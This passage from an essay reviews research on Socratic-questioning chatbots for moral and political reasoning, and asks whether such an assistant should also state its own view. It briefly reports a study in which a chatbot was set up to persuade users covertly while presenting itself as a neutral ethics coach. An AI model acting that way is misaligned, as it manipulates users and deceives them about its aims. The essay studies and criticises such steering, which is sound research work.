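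Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression, based on one player having stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. The question version was whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games is aggressive.

That question is helpful but leading, since it points to the flaw and nearly gives the answer. This does no harm when the reasoning really is flawed and the system never makes a mistake. An assistant could ask the seller in the same style, "He's let you down before, but does that mean you owe him nothing?" But the seller has to decide, among other things, whether the answer is "no". The experiment shows that people can reason better when a system that already has the right answer points them towards it, but not what happens when the system is wrong or when nobody can check.

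The gain that Danry and colleagues report is for flawed statements, and asking questions could produce such a gain just by making people more suspicious of everything. In moral matters, this suspicion might lead someone to doubt a good reason for keeping a promise.

Answering a question and then hinting at something the user might want to explore is a gentler method that also seems to get people thinking. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* found that users of a chatbot that did this put more effort into forming opinions and considered more perspectives than users of simple chatbots did. A chatbot that instead added more information from one perspective didn't have this effect. The topics weren't moral, but the method would suit a user who wants both an answer and something to think about.

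### Questions about guns and abortion

The largest experiments on Socratic dialogue with a chatbot concern political issues with a strong moral element. *Beyond argumentation* describes two, with 5,000 participants in total. In the first, on gun regulation and mental health, a chatbot prompted people to set out arguments for their views. Other participants wrote a reflective paragraph, or used an AI that helped them manage their emotions or corrected their grammar. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly more than the alternatives. The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared the dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme views again moderated them after the dialogue, and they also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments.

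The effects were largest for abortion and among people who started with little confidence in their views, were easily swayed by political leaders, or seldom talked to people from the other party. After a month the effects had partly faded, and they hardly spread to issues that people hadn't discussed. People may have thought through one issue without becoming better at thinking in general.

Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, registered what seems to be the first of these experiments as a test of ways to improve the quality of arguments. Surprisingly, an analysis of the transcripts linked the moderation to people considering other perspectives more, but not to better arguments. That may be enough for the laptop seller, for whom thinking about the uncle matters more than arguing well.

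Participants felt equally in control whether they used the chatbot that changed people's positions or the one that corrected their grammar. *Beyond argumentation* takes this to suggest that the dialogue preserved their autonomy. But the measure may just be insensitive to influence, which people in the first trolley experiment often failed to notice. The experiments also had no group that received a verdict, so they can't show whether people feel freer when they are asked questions than when they are told "it's wrong".

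Making users do the reasoning has costs, too. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. People who defended their own view, and so heard the opposing arguments from the chatbot, moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing view than people who produced those arguments themselves. Those who argued against their own view with the chatbot also felt less able to see the other side's perspective than those who did so in an essay, by 0.53 standard deviations. Perhaps it is hard to explore an unfamiliar position while a chatbot keeps arguing against it.

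People who had done the harder task of arguing against their own view with the chatbot scored slightly higher two weeks later on a general tendency to take other people's perspectives. This finding was exploratory, and the comparison group had only ten people left. For people arguing against their own view, a collaborative chatbot worked better than an adversarial one, so a Socratic assistant should probably avoid sounding like a cross-examiner.

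Less extreme views aren't necessarily better ones. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of views about immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the chatbot. They built a prototype called CONSIDER, which confronts users with an opposing view to help them clarify their own values. Following John Stuart Mill, they argue that meeting an opposing view is useful even when that view is wrong, because people who never defend a belief come to hold it out of habit. By this standard, a user who keeps the same opinion but understands the reasons for it better has benefited, even though a scale of opinions wouldn't show the change.

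Ekşi's student thesis, *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (2026), shows how an experiment might get closer to measuring this. It instructed a Socratic chatbot to ask only one question at a time, probe a specific assumption, and offer no counterarguments or view of its own. The questionnaire asked how confident participants were before and after, whether the conversation had felt like "making up your own mind rather than being led", and whether they now felt better able to defend their position independently. The 159 participants were characters played by a language model, so the results aren't evidence about people. A study with human participants could add a new dilemma to test whether they had actually become better able to defend a position independently. It could also include a control group like the one in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations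 about feminism, in which some participants recorded their views without talking to an AI. This would separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of putting one's thoughts into words.

### How questions can steer

Questions can also steer people even when they contain no stated view, as the three that nudged the seller towards the lie did. Lara and Deckers consider persuasiveness an advantage of their method. They expect people to find a judgment more convincing, and to take more pride in it, when the decision is "completely theirs". But if the questions are biased, people will hold on to the biased conclusion for the same reason.

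*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* develops the proposal under the name SocrAI and argues that the assistant could safely learn its own strategies because it aims only at better arguments. For example, it might learn to ignore a user's inaccuracies and follow the argument to its end. But choosing which mistakes to mention already influences where the conversation goes. *Rage against the authority machines* describes a later version by Lara and Rodríguez-López that calls the assistant's contributions "Socratic nudges" and judges them by how productively the user argues. A user could argue productively for the lie without ever considering the uncle. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says it is still unclear how moral advisers could avoid influencing people subconsciously.

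Describing an assistant as Socratic or neutral doesn't help users tell whether it is covertly persuading them. Teng and colleagues told their covertly persuasive chatbot that it was an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position", and that the main aim was to make people's ratings "more justified and more reflective". A developer could honestly describe a Socratic assistant in the same words.

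Even fair questions can favour one side. In *The Maieutic Machine*, Rossi suggests that an AI ask users whether they would reach the same conclusion in the position of the person most exposed to the risks. In the laptop case that person is the uncle, so the question favours honesty. It is still a good question, because few useful questions are completely neutral.

Developers can at least check for bias without human participants. They could describe to an assistant one seller who plans to lie and another who plans to keep the promise at a loss of $100, then compare how hard it questions each. If it challenges only the first, it is in effect taking a side and should say so.

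Another remedy is to give each perspective its own labelled speaker. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), groups of people discuss ethical scenarios with several AI personas. Simply telling a model to "adopt a deontological perspective" often produced vague or complicated replies, so the researchers refined the personas until people in pilot sessions found that each represented its perspective consistently. A user who knows that one speaker represents duties and another represents consequences can give either less weight, though someone still has to choose which perspectives to include.

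### Users who want an answer

Jason, who wore the dirty T-shirt to the birthday party, asked whether he was wrong. If the assistant replies "What do you mean by wrong?", he may reasonably feel that it is dodging the question. Sliwa's engaged couple would have a stronger complaint if a friend only asked them questions, because that would leave the problem to the two people least able to judge it fairly. The same is true of the laptop seller.

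Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a Collective Intelligence Project survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77% wished that AI did a better job of providing alternative viewpoints and corrective information. Many users therefore want more than agreement. But the survey gives little support to an assistant that only asks questions, because providing viewpoints and corrections means telling people things.

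Withholding a verdict can also mislead. Suppose someone asks whether it's wrong to take money from a confused grandmother's purse, and the assistant replies by asking what they think. People usually ask an open question when the answer is open, so the reply suggests that reasonable people might approve of the theft. Lara and Deckers' assistant could partly avoid this, because it may point out false facts, contradictions and unusual values. But a user who is asked "Do you know that this is not a common value?" learns only that the view is unpopular.

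Neutrality is easier to defend on abortion, where developers already ask assistants to be reticent, than on lying to an uncle for $100. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed CONSIDER for disagreements in which several coherent moral frameworks support opposing answers, and the lie is not really such a case.

### Stating a view after the user has reasoned

An assistant could ask for the user's view and reasons, follow up with a question or two, and then say what it thinks. It might first ask the seller, "What would you say if he saw the listing?" After the seller answers, it could say, "I think you should tell him the truth, because he's relying on you. The best argument on your side is that he could probably find another laptop at that price." Ending with the assistant's view gives Jason his answer, avoids implying that theft from a grandmother is an open question, and discloses any opinion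 that might have shaped the questions.

People who answer first can still be swayed by the advice that follows, as the military cadets and the AdviceAI participants were. But a user who has written down an answer can see that it has changed and ask why, which is harder for people who get the advice first.

Users might also learn to type anything in the first box and wait for the verdict. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, which recommends questions like those of Danry and colleagues, warns that measures to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire and that developers should test them with users. A fair test would compare an immediate verdict, questions alone, and questions followed by a verdict, then return two weeks later and ask everyone to think about a new promise. If people who expected a verdict put less thought into the questions, the assistant could give its view only to users who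 ask for it, except where staying silent would make a clear wrong look debatable.
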